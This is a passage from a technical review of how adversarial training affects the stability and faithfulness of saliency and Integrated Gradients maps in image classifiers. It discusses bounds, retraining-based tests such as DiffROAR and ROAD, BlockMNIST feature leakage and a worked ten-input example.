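Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, argue that tests based only on small input changes do not distinguish a fragile attribution method from a fragile model. They propose comparing an image's attribution map only with the maps of nearby images that have almost the same logit for the predicted class. In one of their examples, uniform noise between −0.05 and 0.05 changed the prediction for about half of an image's noisy copies, and noise up to 0.06 changed it for 85%. A noise test that discards those copies keeps only the ones whose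 prediction stayed the same, which may make a fragile model look more stable than it is.

Their objection is weaker when the aim is to compare training methods, because the test should then measure the model's influence on the map. But a robust model's logits usually change less under a given perturbation, so part of its advantage in input-side stability may reflect steadier outputs.

### Why a stable prediction can have an unstable gradient

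A function can stay almost constant while its slope changes a lot. Take f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(100x), which stays within 0.01 of the line y = x. Its slope is 1 + cos(100x), which falls from 2 at x = 0 to 0 at x ≈ 0.031, while the function rises by only 0.031. Adversarial training penalises the rise in the loss within the budget, so it may leave small ripples like these in place even though they make a gradient map unstable.

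With many inputs, the Hessian matrix H of second derivatives describes how fast the gradient changes. A small perturbation δ changes the gradient by about Hδ. Ghorbani and colleagues used this to explain why saliency maps are fragile.

Dombrowski and colleagues gave a geometric version in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019). The gradient is perpendicular to the surface formed by all inputs with the same output score, so if the surface bends, an attacker can move along it and turn the gradient without changing the score. For example, moving 0.1 along a circle of radius 0.5 turns the gradient by about 11 degrees, but the same move along a circle of radius 0.05 turns it by about 115 degrees. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour show in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) that the two descriptions are equivalent up to normalisation.

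An attribution map rescaled for display shows only the gradient's direction. How fast this direction changes with the input depends on the second derivatives divided by the gradient's length. Adversarial training shortens the gradient, so if the second derivatives stayed the same, halving the gradient's length would double the rate of change. The rescaled map therefore becomes more stable only if adversarial training reduces the second derivatives by a larger factor than it reduces the gradient's length.

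Bhusal and colleagues worked out a bound for a one-layer model F(x) = A(w · x), where A is a smooth activation function. The gradient is A′(w · x)w. If the input moves from x to x′, the score w · x changes by at most ‖w‖ ‖x′ − x‖, so A′ changes by at most that amount times the largest value of |A″|. Multiplying by the length of w gives

‖∇F(x′) − ∇F(x)‖ ≤ max|A″| × ‖w‖² × ‖x′ − x‖

The two-feature model from the earlier PGD example can serve as a check on the bound, with the logistic loss as A. Its weights were (2, −0.5), so ‖w‖² = 4.25, and the logistic loss has a second derivative of at most 0.25. The attack moved the input by (−0.1, +0.1), a distance of 0.141. The bound is therefore 0.25 × 4.25 × 0.141 ≈ 0.150, and the actual change of 0.126 falls within it.

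For Integrated Gradients with baseline u, the bound is

‖IG(x′, u) − IG(x, u)‖ ≤ (max|A′| × ‖w‖ + ½ max|A″| × ‖w‖² × ‖x − u‖) × ‖x′ − x‖

The first term remains even without curvature, because Integrated Gradients multiplies each average gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, and that difference changes with the image.

These bounds suggest that smaller weights and smoother activations make attributions more stable, but they don't cover changes in a gradient map's pattern, which are the most visible kind of instability. In a one-layer model, the gradient is always a multiple of w, so changing the input changes the map's strength but not its pattern, unless A′ changes sign or becomes zero. The patterns of real saliency maps change because hidden layers combine the inputs differently at different points. The bounds also don't apply to ReLU activations, whose slope jumps from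 0 to 1.

### When training for stable attributions equals adversarial training

For one-layer models, Chalasani and colleagues proved that ordinary training with a particular penalty on unstable attributions is the same as adversarial training. The loss has the same convex form, g(−y w · x), as in their work on sparsity. Their penalty applies Integrated Gradients to the loss, with the original image x as the baseline and a perturbed image x′ as the input. The attributions IG(x, x′) divide the change in the loss among the pixels, and the theorem is

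L(x) + max over ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖IG(x, x′)‖₁ = max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(x + δ)

To prove it, let Δ = x′ − x. In a one-layer model, each pixel's attribution is the change in the loss multiplied by wᵢΔᵢ / (w · Δ). The absolute attributions therefore sum to

(|L(x′) − L(x)| / |w · Δ|) × Σ|wᵢΔᵢ|

The first factor is the average slope of the loss between the two images. Because g is convex, this slope is greatest when the perturbation raises the loss as much as ε allows. The second factor is at most ε‖w‖₁, since no pixel can change by more than ε. The usual l-infinity attack, Δᵢ = −yε sign(wᵢ), maximises both factors. It also makes every pixel contribute in the same direction, so the second factor, Σ|wᵢΔᵢ|, equals |w · Δ| and cancels the denominator of the first. Only the rise in the loss remains, and adding it to L(x) gives the adversarial loss.

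In the two-feature example, the attack raised the loss by 0.108. It lowered the score by 0.2 through the first feature and 0.05 through the second, so the attributions are 0.086 and 0.022, which sum to the increase in loss.

Chen and colleagues, a team that overlaps with Chalasani's, showed that penalising the plain sum of the Integrated Gradients attributions, instead of the sum of their absolute values, gives exactly Mądry and colleagues' objective for any network. This is because the attributions sum to the change in the loss. In a plain sum, however, positive and negative attributions can cancel. If one pixel has an attribution of +5 and another −4.9, the loss rises by only 0.1, while the absolute values sum to 9.9. The worst perturbation causes no such cancellation in a one-layer model, but in a deep network a pixel's effect depends on the other pixels. A perturbation can therefore change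 many attributions while barely raising the loss, and adversarial training would hardly penalise it.

Even the penalty with absolute values is only a stand-in for stability. A user would care about the difference between two complete maps, IG(x′, u) − IG(x, u), both computed from the same baseline u. Chalasani and colleagues replaced this difference with IG(x, x′), and the model's output with its loss, because they expected the results to be similar. The two versions agree for a linear function but not in general. For any network, the changes in the attributions must sum to the change in the function they explain. A large change in output therefore means that the map has changed, but the map can also change when the output barely does.

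### Results under attacks on the explanation

Chen and colleagues tested whether adversarial training helps in deep networks anyway. They compared it with standard training and with two methods that train for stable attributions. IG-NORM adds the penalty with absolute values to the ordinary loss, and IG-SUM-NORM adds a similar penalty to the adversarial loss. They attacked Integrated Gradients maps with Ghorbani and colleagues' method, using only test images the model classified correctly. The datasets were MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, GTSRB (photographs of traffic signs) and Flower (photographs of flowers). They measured top-k overlap over the 100 highest-ranked pixels, or 1,000 for Flower.

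| Dataset | Measure | Standard | Adversarial training | IG-NORM | IG-SUM-NORM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Top-k overlap | 46.61% | 62.56% | 71.36% | 72.45% |
| MNIST | Rank correlation | 0.1758 | 0.2422 | 0.2841 | 0.3111 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Top-k overlap | 39.01% | 46.12% | 59.22% | 72.08% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Rank correlation | 0.4610 | 0.6251 | 0.6171 | 0.6747 |
| GTSRB | Top-k overlap | 54.16% | 68.85% | 74.81% | 74.04% |
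| GTSRB | Rank correlation | 0.6790 | 0.7520 | 0.7555 | 0.7684 |
| Flower | Top-k overlap | 8.12% | 55.87% | 64.68% | 66.33% |
| Flower | Rank correlation | 0.4978 | 0.7784 | 0.7591 | 0.7974 |

Adversarial training improved both measures on every dataset, but IG-SUM-NORM always did better. In top-k overlap, adversarial training achieved about four fifths of the best method's improvement on Flower but only about a fifth on Fashion-MNIST. On those two datasets, adversarial training also had a higher rank correlation than IG-NORM, which trains for stable attributions without the adversarial loss.

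The comparison may understate what training for stable attributions can do. On MNIST, the penalty was still between 10 and 20 when IG-NORM training stopped, while the ordinary loss was about 1. Chen and colleagues suspected that the cause was either numerical problems with the second derivatives the method needs or a network design poorly suited to stable attributions. *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness* (2020) also treats training for stable attributions as an extension of the adversarial objective.

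In a newer comparison with larger networks, Mehrpanah and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks and ViT-B/16 vision transformers on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They attacked each gradient map to turn its direction as far as possible, with a very small penalty for changing the model's outputs. Their score is essentially 2 sin(α/2), where α is the angle between the old and new maps, so it ranges from 0 for no change to 2 for a complete reversal.

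For ResNet-50, adversarial training reduced the average score from 0.61 to 0.21, or from about 36 degrees to 12. For the transformer, the score fell from 0.11 to 0.08, or from about 6 degrees to 5. The ResNet scores varied widely, with standard deviations of 0.5 for standard training and 0.3 for adversarial training. Since the score ignores the gradient's length, the improvement can't come merely from smaller gradients.

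The listed computational cost of adversarial training includes only one extra gradient with respect to the input, which fits a one-step attack better than PGD. Standard training with a high learning rate also did better than adversarial training in this comparison, reducing the scores to 0.10 and 0.07 and giving more accurate models.

A stability score needs an accuracy figure beside it, as another of their results shows. Replacing the ReLU activations of a trained ResNet-50 with smoother ones lowered the score to 0.00, but accuracy fell to 10%, the level of random guessing.

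### Sparser maps, but less stable relative to the output

Bhusal and colleagues studied the sparsity, both kinds of stability, and faithfulness of attributions in the same models. They used a small convolutional network for Fashion-MNIST, a wide residual network for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 for Imagenette. For each dataset, they trained a standard model, a robust model and a robust model with an extra layer that smooths its internal activations. They evaluated the attributions on 1,000 test images per dataset that all three models classified correctly.

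They measured faithfulness with ROAD, which removes the highest-ranked pixels, fills the gaps with noisy estimates based on the surrounding pixels, and records the drop in the model's performance. Their summary score averages this drop over successive removals, so higher is better. In the table, the first figure in each cell is for the plain gradient and the second is for Integrated Gradients.

| Dataset | Measure | Standard | Robust | Robust with smoothing |
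|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Gini index (higher is sparser) | 0.54 / 0.77 | 0.74 / 0.83 | 0.73 / 0.82 |
| Fashion-MNIST | ROS (lower is better) | 11.03 / 7.26 | 13.12 / 9.19 | 11.77 / 8.56 |
| Fashion-MNIST | ROAD score (higher is better) | 0.22 / 0.32 | 0.21 / 0.31 | 0.23 / 0.28 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gini index | 0.49 / 0.61 | 0.68 / 0.71 | 0.67 / 0.71 |
| CIFAR-10 | ROS | 2.33 / 4.25 | 2.55 / 4.48 | 2.54 / 4.36 |
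| CIFAR-10 | ROAD score | 0.20 / 0.42 | 0.23 / 0.49 | 0.24 / 0.49 |
| Imagenette | Gini index | 0.51 / 0.63 | 0.53 / 0.66 | 0.54 / 0.67 |
| Imagenette | ROS | 2.74 / 5.56 | 2.88 / 5.60 | 2.77 / 5.57 |
| Imagenette | ROAD score | 0.13 / 0.33 | 0.13 / 0.40 | 0.19 / 0.38 |

Adversarial training made the maps sparser in all six comparisons, and much sparser for the plain gradient on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. It also made them more stable under Gaussian noise on every dataset, as measured by SSIM. Part of that improvement may come from sparsity, because two mostly blank maps can look similar even if their few highlighted pixels differ. Faithfulness improved in three of the six comparisons, stayed the same in one and fell slightly in two.

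Surprisingly, ROS got worse in all six comparisons. Bhusal and colleagues concluded that adversarial training can make explanations change even when the logits barely do. The consistent direction supports this conclusion, but most of the differences are small, and the table gives no measure of variation between images or training runs. For Integrated Gradients on CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised ROS by 0.23, but the two values Bhusal and colleagues give for the model with smoothing differ by almost as much (4.36 in their main results and 4.16 in a later comparison of filters).

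ROS also has two features that count against robust models. One is that it divides by the change in the logits. Suppose a perturbation changes every attribution by 10% in both a standard and a robust model, but changes the logits by 0.5 in the standard model and 0.25 in the robust one. The robust model's ROS is then twice as high, although its map changed by the same proportion.

ROS also divides the change in each pixel's attribution by the original value, so a rise from 0.001 to 0.002 counts as much as a rise from 1 to 2. Sparse maps contain many values near zero, so ROS can be high because of changes too small to see in the map. Bhusal and colleagues report only the final ratio, so their results don't distinguish these effects from a real loss of stability. A fairer test might compare images with similar logits, as Kiourti and colleagues do, but measure the change in the map's direction,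 as Mehrpanah and colleagues do.

### Unusual budgets and weak robustness

The training budgets make the results harder to compare with other work. For Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, Bhusal and colleagues used an l-infinity budget of 0.1 and 40 PGD steps. On a scale from 0 to 1, that budget is about 25/255, three times the usual budget for CIFAR-10. Their robust CIFAR-10 model classified 80.5% of unmodified images correctly and 54.3% under PGD. Mądry and colleagues' model reached 45.8% under a 20-step attack with a budget of only 8/255. Bhusal and colleagues may therefore have tested with a weaker attack than their training budget suggests, or their budget may apply to rescaled pixel values.

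For Imagenette, the budget was only 1/255 and the step size was 2/255. Each step could push any pixel with a nonzero gradient to the edge of its permitted range, so the attack lacked the gradual search that distinguishes PGD from repeated one-step attacks. Accuracy on unmodified images fell from 96.3% to 70.8%, a large drop for such a small budget. Accuracy under attack rose only from 1.6% to 12.2%, barely above the 10% expected from random guessing among ten classes. Because the adversarially trained model was hardly robust, the Imagenette results provide little evidence about robust models.

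### Smoothing the feature maps

Bhusal and colleagues suspected that rapid fluctuations in a network's internal activations make its gradients unstable. To reduce them, they added a smoothing block after the first convolutional or residual block:

output = M + Conv(G(M))

M is the feature map, the grid of activations in each channel. G blurs each channel with a fixed 3-by-3 Gaussian filter, and Conv is a learned layer that mixes the channels at each position. Adding the result to M keeps the fine detail available to later layers. The block is active during both the PGD attack and the weight update.

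Smoothing kept nearly all the gain in sparsity and improved SSIM further, especially on Imagenette. It also improved ROS over plain adversarial training in all six comparisons in the main table, but never to the standard model's level. Accuracy changed little on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, but fell from 70.8% to 66.6% on Imagenette.

For the plain gradient on CIFAR-10, the smoothing block barely changed ROS, which went from 2.55 to 2.54. Compared with the standard model, ROS was 0.22 higher without the block and 0.21 higher with it in its usual place. Placing it after the second or third residual block was slightly worse than leaving it out, with increases of 0.23 and 0.24.

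Other filters gave mixed results. On Imagenette, averaging neighbouring activations or taking their median brought ROS below the standard model's for both attribution methods. But for Integrated Gradients on Fashion-MNIST, the same filters raised it from 9.19 to 10.18 and 11.94. Bhusal and colleagues concluded that local smoothing in general, not just the Gaussian filter, stabilises explanations, though the Fashion-MNIST result shows that it can also make them less stable.

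### How people rated the maps

Bhusal and colleagues also asked 65 graduate students, all with at least a year's experience in computer vision, to rate plain gradient maps. The students saw maps from all three models for ten Fashion-MNIST images and ten CIFAR-10 images, in random order and without knowing which model had produced each map. They rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) whether each map gave enough information to understand the model's decision and whether it led them to trust the classification.

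| Average rating | Standard | Robust | Robust with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient information | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Trust in the classification | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |

The students clearly preferred the robust models' maps to the standard model's, but their average ratings for the robust model without smoothing were close to the neutral midpoint of 3. Smoothing raised the trust rating by only 0.06, with standard deviations of about 1. When the students chose the most comprehensible of three maps side by side, 58% chose the smoothed robust model's map, 27% the robust model's map without smoothing, and 15% the standard model's. In their comments, they described the standard maps as too noisy and the robust ones as "sharper but incomplete".

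These ratings measure how convincing the maps look, because the students did no task that tested their understanding of the models. The robust models' maps made the students more willing to trust those models, even though they were about ten percentage points less accurate than the standard models on unmodified images from both datasets.

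## Do the maps show which pixels the model relies on?

Robust models' gradients usually do better than standard models' in tests of faithfulness, most clearly on artificial images where the experimenter has inserted the features that determine the label. Tests on photographs are harder to interpret because they mostly measure how much information the highlighted pixels contain about the label, and the model may not have used that information.

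### Maps that barely depend on the model

An explanation of a model should change when the model does. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first test, they replaced a trained classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the saliency maps before and after. In the second, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than chance on new images, so its maps should differ clearly from those of a network trained on the true labels.

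Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation did not, and its maps hardly changed even when every layer had random weights. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. After several blocks of layers had been randomized, a viewer could still make out the bird in the map, and the ranking of pixels by absolute attribution still resembled the original, but the signs of the attributions were unrelated to the original ones. Integrated Gradients multiplies an average gradient by the pixel values, so the image remains visible in the map even when the gradient is noise.

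Gradient maps from untrained convolutional networks can also outline objects. Adebayo and colleagues explained why, using a network with a single convolutional filter. The gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby units are active, and that pattern is the same throughout a uniform area but changes at an edge, so the map can trace an object even when the filter is random. Robust models' gradients follow edges closely, so their maps may likewise trace objects without showing which pixels the models rely on.

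*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the results of these tests depend on the images used, and replaces the tests with tasks in which each picture contains several objects but only one determines the label. Guided Backpropagation passes the new tests. Passing such a test shows only that a map depends on the model, not that it highlights the right pixels.

### Changing the gradient without changing the predictions

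Plain gradients have a different weakness. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) showed in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that adding the same function g(x) to every logit adds ∇g(x) to each logit's gradient but leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

Suppose a classifier has two input pixels and two classes, with logits z(1) = 2x₁ and z(2) = 0. The gradient of z(1) is (2, 0), which correctly shows that only the first pixel matters. Adding 5x₂ to both logits gives z(1) = 2x₁ + 5x₂ and z(2) = 5x₂. The difference between the logits is still 2x₁, so every prediction stays the same. But the gradient of z(1) is now (2, 5), so a map of it highlights the second pixel even though that pixel has no effect on the predictions.

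A faithfulness test that tracks the logit would confirm the wrong map. Setting the second pixel to zero lowers z(1) by 5x₂, so the test would rate that pixel as important. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore recommend tracking probabilities or accuracy instead. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) shows how someone could modify a model to exploit the trick against methods like Grad-CAM.

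A shared term does not affect the gradient of the loss, because the loss depends only on the probabilities. But Srinivas and Fleuret point out that fast, shallow ripples, like those in the earlier example of an unstable gradient, can change this gradient while barely changing the loss.

Adversarial training doesn't rule out either trick. PGD and the weight updates both use the cross-entropy loss, so adding the same term to every logit affects neither of them. Adding such a term to a robust model would change its logit gradients but not its robustness. Adversarial training may also leave small ripples in place, because they barely raise the worst-case loss.

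These arguments concern models that could exist, which may differ from the models that training produces. There is no obvious reason training would make a network learn a large shared term that doesn't contribute to its predictions. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether trained robust models have informative gradients.

### DiffROAR

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli ran the most extensive of these experiments in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021). They tested the assumption behind every gradient map, that pixels with larger gradients matter more to the prediction. Their measure, DiffROAR, extends the Remove and Retrain test.

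1. Train a standard or robust model on the original images.
2. Rank the pixels of every training and test image by the size of the gradient of the predicted class's logit.
3. Make one copy of the dataset that keeps only the top k% of pixels in each image, and another that keeps only the bottom k%. Set all other pixels to zero.
4. Train a new network of the same design on each copy, and measure its accuracy on test images masked in the same way.
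5. Subtract the second accuracy from the first.

DiffROAR(k) = accuracy with the top k% − accuracy with the bottom k%

If the new networks reach 70% and 55%, the score is 15 percentage points. A random ranking scores zero on average. A negative score means the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful than those with the largest. At k = 100% the two copies are identical, so the score is always zero.

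Shah and colleagues used four image datasets, including SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and ImageNet-10, which contains 80,000 ImageNet photographs grouped into ten broad classes. They trained the robust models with PGD, using various l2 and l-infinity budgets, and averaged the scores over five runs.

| Dataset | Network | Standard model's score | Robust models' scores |
|---|---|---|---|
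| SVHN | Two hidden layers | Positive | Positive and much higher |
| Fashion-MNIST | Two hidden layers | Near zero for most k | Positive |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | Negative for k below about 40% | Positive |
| ImageNet-10 | ResNet-18 | Negative for k below about 40% | Positive |

On all four datasets, training with larger perturbation budgets gave higher scores. With 10% of the pixels kept on SVHN, robust networks scored roughly 10 to 30 points higher than standard ones. Shah and colleagues also tried three other convolutional designs. With 20% of the pixels kept, the standard versions scored about −5, 2 and 1 points, while those trained with an l-infinity budget of 6/255 scored about 15.

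The pattern held under several changes to the method. Filling the removed pixels with random noise instead of zeros made no difference, nor did changing the learning rate, momentum or weight decay of the new networks. Ranking pixels by the gradient of the loss gave similar results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10. A term shared by all the logits can't affect that gradient, so such terms evidently don't explain the robust models' advantage.

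Two other checks were less favourable. When Shah and colleagues multiplied each gradient entry by the sign of the pixel value and ranked the signed results, the standard ResNet-18 did better than it had with absolute values when fewer than half the pixels remained. Robust models still did better than the standard model, but some of its poor performance seems to come from ignoring signs in the ranking. When they skipped the retraining and tested the original models on masked images, standard and robust networks with two hidden layers both had positive scores. They attribute this inconsistency to how unusual the masked images are.

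All these results concern images. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) warns that adversarial training can make explanations less faithful for other kinds of data, where robust features may not match patterns people recognise.

### What retraining measures

Like Kim and colleagues' tests, DiffROAR trains new networks, so it doesn't directly show which pixels the original model used. Suppose every image contains the same clue twice, once on the left and once on the right, and the original model uses only the left copy. A faithful map highlights the left copy, but a new network trained on the remaining pixels does equally well using the right copy, so the score is zero even though the map is correct.

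Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the method fails on redundant data, and that it assumes the new networks learn the same features as the original. They support the assumption with evidence that networks of the same design tend to learn similar features. That evidence supports it less well when the training images differ, because a network trained on only the lowest-ranked tenth of the pixels can't use features that the mask has removed and has to learn others.

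The shape of a mask can also reveal the image's class. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, trained a ResNet-18 on the masks alone, without pixel values. On CIFAR-10, it classified almost 80% of the images correctly for one attribution method, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images. If a mask follows the outline of a horse, a new network can recognise the horse from that outline. In DiffROAR, the masks also depend on the class that the original model predicted, so they can reveal that prediction to the new network.

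The arrangement of the removed pixels also biases the test. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) removed half the pixels from photographs of birds, either at random or as a single random rectangle. New networks reached 71% accuracy with scattered pixels removed and 28% with a rectangle removed, though neither mask used any information about a model. The pixels left after scattered removal still give a coarse view of the whole bird, whereas a large rectangle can hide it.

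Blurring a saliency map makes its mask more like a rectangle. Song and colleagues found that a Gaussian blur improved results on the Remove and Retrain test in 76 of 81 comparisons. Blurring uses no information about the model, so it can't make a map show more about what the model does. The test's bias toward blurred maps might account for part of the advantage that Kim and colleagues found for robust models, since l2 training makes gradients smoother.

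ROAD, which Rong and colleagues designed to hide the shape of the mask, also gives better scores to blurred maps. In Song and colleagues' tests, blurring improved the ROAD score in 78 of 81 comparisons. This adds to the doubts about Bhusal and colleagues' ROAD scores, which favoured robust models in only half of the comparisons.

These biases affect the two halves of Shah and colleagues' finding differently. When k is 50%, the top mask keeps exactly the pixels that the bottom mask removes, so the shapes of the two masks contain the same information about the class. Robust models still scored positive at this setting, so mask shape alone is unlikely to explain their success.

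The negative scores of the standard ResNets are less reliable because they appear only below about 40%, where the two masks can differ in shape. If the pixels with the largest gradients were bunched together and those with the smallest were scattered across the image, the scattered pixels could be more useful just because they were spread out. Shah and colleagues varied the network, the training settings and how they filled the masked pixels, but didn't compare masks of matched shape.

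Newer work hasn't settled on a better test for photographs. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a review, shows that four common faithfulness tests rank attribution methods differently. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI scans, reports that results depend on the size of the altered regions, what replaces them, and whether the test measures the model's confidence in the predicted class or the true class.

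### BlockMNIST and feature leakage

Shah and colleagues avoided most of these problems by building images in which they knew where the evidence was. Each BlockMNIST image consists of two square blocks, one above the other. The signal block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The null block contains the same pattern of lines in every image. The signal block is at the top in half of the images and at the bottom in the rest.

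Standard and robust networks both classified 99.99% of test images correctly. Blanking the null block changed almost none of their predictions, so a faithful map should presumably highlight only the digit. The standard networks' gradients highlighted both blocks. Shah and colleagues trained the robust networks with l2 budgets of 2 and 4, and these networks' gradients highlighted the digit and left the null block nearly blank. The results were the same for other pairs of digits and for a version with all ten digits.

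The stray highlights in the null block looked like parts of digits. Shah and colleagues suspected that a standard model's gradient highlights places where evidence appears in other images as well as in the current one, which they call feature leakage. To test this, they made a control dataset, BlockMNIST-Top, in which the digit is always at the top. If leakage were the cause, the highlights in the null block should disappear, because no training image has a digit there.

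In this version, the standard networks' gradients did highlight only the digit, but the networks had changed too. When Shah and colleagues moved the digit to the bottom, accuracy fell from 100% to about 55%, barely better than guessing. Training without digits at the bottom doesn't teach a network to respond to them there, so its gradient there is small.

Shah and colleagues also showed that the stray highlights were not left over from the random starting weights. On their four real datasets, gradients were at least ten times as large after training as before it, and the two sets of gradients were uncorrelated.

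Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) later reported a smaller benefit in *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density*. They applied Integrated Gradients to BlockMNIST and measured leakage as the l2 norm of the attributions in the null block.

| Training method | Leakage | Accuracy on unmodified images | Accuracy under l-infinity PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.657 | 99.12% | 0.00% |
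| Adversarial, one-step attack | 3.324 | 99.02% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial, PGD | 2.313 | 98.97% | 28.05% |
| Penalty on the input gradient | 3.461 | 94.56% | 21.14% |
| Yang and colleagues' method | 2.259 | 93.05% | 29.36% |

PGD training reduced the leakage by 37%. The gradient penalty made the network more robust but barely affected leakage, so Yang and colleagues concluded that robustness alone isn't enough to prevent it. Their method penalises the gradient of the probability that the classifier implicitly assigns to the image, instead of the gradient for one class. It reduced leakage slightly more than PGD training but lowered accuracy by about six points.

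These figures don't necessarily contradict the clean maps in Shah and colleagues' experiment. The PGD-trained network was only weakly robust to l-infinity attacks, and a larger perturbation budget might have reduced leakage further. The measure also depends on the overall size of the attributions as well as their pattern. The share of attribution that falls in the null block would be a better guide to what a viewer sees.

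Researchers still use BlockMNIST to study leakage. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) reports a leakage of 3.597 for a standard network with 99.17% accuracy. The researchers reduced the leakage by correcting the trained model with a single cleaned image instead of retraining it adversarially.

### An example with ten inputs

Shah and colleagues simplified the problem enough to work through by hand. Each input has ten numbers. One of the first five, chosen at random, equals the label, +1 or −1, and the other nine are zero. The last five never contain any information. For example, if position 3 contains +1, the label is +1 and the only evidence for it is in position 3.

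A simple solution is to add up the first five positions:

s = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅

The score is 1, which gives the right answer. The gradient is correctly 0 in the last five positions, which never matter, but it is 1 in each of the first five, so it doesn't distinguish position 3 from the four others where the evidence could have been. Standard networks with 10,000 hidden neurons learned this kind of solution, even though they could have represented a more selective one.

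Summing is a poor strategy under attack. With an l-infinity budget of 0.35, an attacker can lower position 3 to 0.65 and each of the other four to −0.35. The score is then 0.65 − 1.4 = −0.75, and the answer is wrong. A more robust network ignores small values and responds only to large ones:

s = Σ [max(0, 3xᵢ − 1) − max(0, −3xᵢ − 1)]

where the sum runs over the first five positions. Each term is zero unless xᵢ is above 1/3 or below −1/3. Under the same attack, position 3 contributes 3 × 0.65 − 1 = 0.95 and each of the other four contributes −0.05, for a total of 0.75. The answer stays right. At the original input, only the term for position 3 is active, so the gradient is 3 there and 0 everywhere else.

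When Shah and colleagues trained networks against attacks with this budget, the gradients did highlight the right position. The standard and robust networks all classified every test example correctly, so their accuracy did not reveal this difference.

### The theorem and its assumptions

Shah and colleagues proved a more general result for the standard network. The input consists of d blocks of numbers. One block, chosen at random from the first half, contains yu*, where y is the label and u* is a fixed vector of length 1. Every block also contains random noise of length at most η. The network has one hidden layer with ReLU activations and infinitely many neurons.

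By Theorem 1, if η is less than 1/(10d), there is a maximum-margin classifier whose loss gradient has the same nonzero length in each of the first d/2 blocks and is zero in the rest. A maximum-margin classifier maximizes its lowest score for the correct label, over all possible examples, for a given size of weights. In the ten-input example, the theorem's classifier behaves like the simple sum.

To apply this result to a trained network, Shah and colleagues have to assume that training converges, because Chizat and Bach had shown only that gradient descent on such a network reaches a maximum-margin classifier if it converges. The theorem also shows only that one maximum-margin classifier leaks, and others might not. The experiments with 10,000 neurons suggest that training finds the one that leaks. The theorem covers only data in fixed positions with very little noise, which is very different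 from photographs.

They have no such theorem for robust networks. They conjectured that the thresholded network above, up to scaling, is the maximum-margin solution under attacks with a budget close to 0.5, and they proved that its gradient highlights only the signal. The conjecture as stated fails in the ten-input example. With a budget of 0.45, position 3 contributes 0.65 while the other four together contribute −1.4, so the network's answer is wrong. Raising the threshold from 1/3 to 1/2 fixes this, and the gradient still highlights only position 3. The example therefore doesn't refute the general idea, but there is no proof that adversarial training leads to such a network.

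### Is a leaking gradient wrong?

The summing network's gradient describes the network accurately. It is 1 in position 1 because lowering that position by 0.1 would lower the score by 0.1, whether or not the evidence is there. The attack exploited this weakness, which a map that highlighted only position 3 would not have shown.

The disagreement is about what the map is for. A gradient shows where a small change to the image would affect the score, but someone looking at a saliency map usually wants to know which parts of the image led to the prediction. Shah and colleagues accept that leakage seems natural in hindsight, since the gradient reflects how the network would respond if part of a digit appeared in the null block. But they object that a viewer would take the highlight to mean that the null pattern itself was important.

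In the ten-input example, a different attribution method, Integrated Gradients, solves the problem without any change to the network. With a baseline of zero, it gives no attribution to positions that are already zero, so position 3 gets the full score of 1. BlockMNIST is harder because the null block isn't blank. Integrated Gradients leaked there for standard networks, as did the four other methods Shah and colleagues tried.

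Adversarial training changes the network more than it corrects a false map. The thresholded network doesn't respond to small changes in empty positions, so the positions where a small change affects the score are nearly the same as the positions that contain the evidence. The match is imperfect because a change of more than 1/3 in position 1 would affect the score, even though the gradient there is zero.

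### A robust model's map explains the robust model

The two networks in the ten-input example give the same answer on every unmodified input but compute it differently. Someone who used the robust network's map to explain the standard network's answer would conclude that only position 3 matters, and miss the four other positions through which an attacker could change that answer. Real models differ in more ways, since the standard one may also rely on fine patterns that the robust one learned not to use during adversarial training.

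An experiment by Srinivas and Fleuret seems to suggest otherwise. They trained four ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. The first was a standard network, and the second had a penalty on the size of its gradients. The third was trained to make its logit gradients match the direction in which images become more typical of their class, and the fourth was trained to do the opposite. They used each network's gradient map to rank an image's pixels, replaced the lowest-ranked ones with the image's average value, and measured how well the standard network still classified the result.

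The standard network kept more of its accuracy with maps from the second or third network than with its own. By this measure, the other models' gradients explained its behaviour better than its own gradients did. Every measurement used the same network, which was a sensible precaution because a robust network might classify altered images more accurately regardless of which map was used to choose the pixels.

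But a map scores well on this test if it finds pixels that the standard network doesn't need, and almost any good classifier can probably do without plain background. A map can therefore score well by separating object from background and still miss features that the standard network uses and a robust model doesn't, such as a faint texture on the object. Also, none of the four networks was adversarially trained, though gradient penalties have similar effects when the allowed perturbations are small.

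A robust model's map is at best a guess about where to look when explaining decisions that a standard model has already made. Anyone who wants to use such maps to explain future decisions would have to deploy the robust model itself and accept its lower accuracy on unmodified images.

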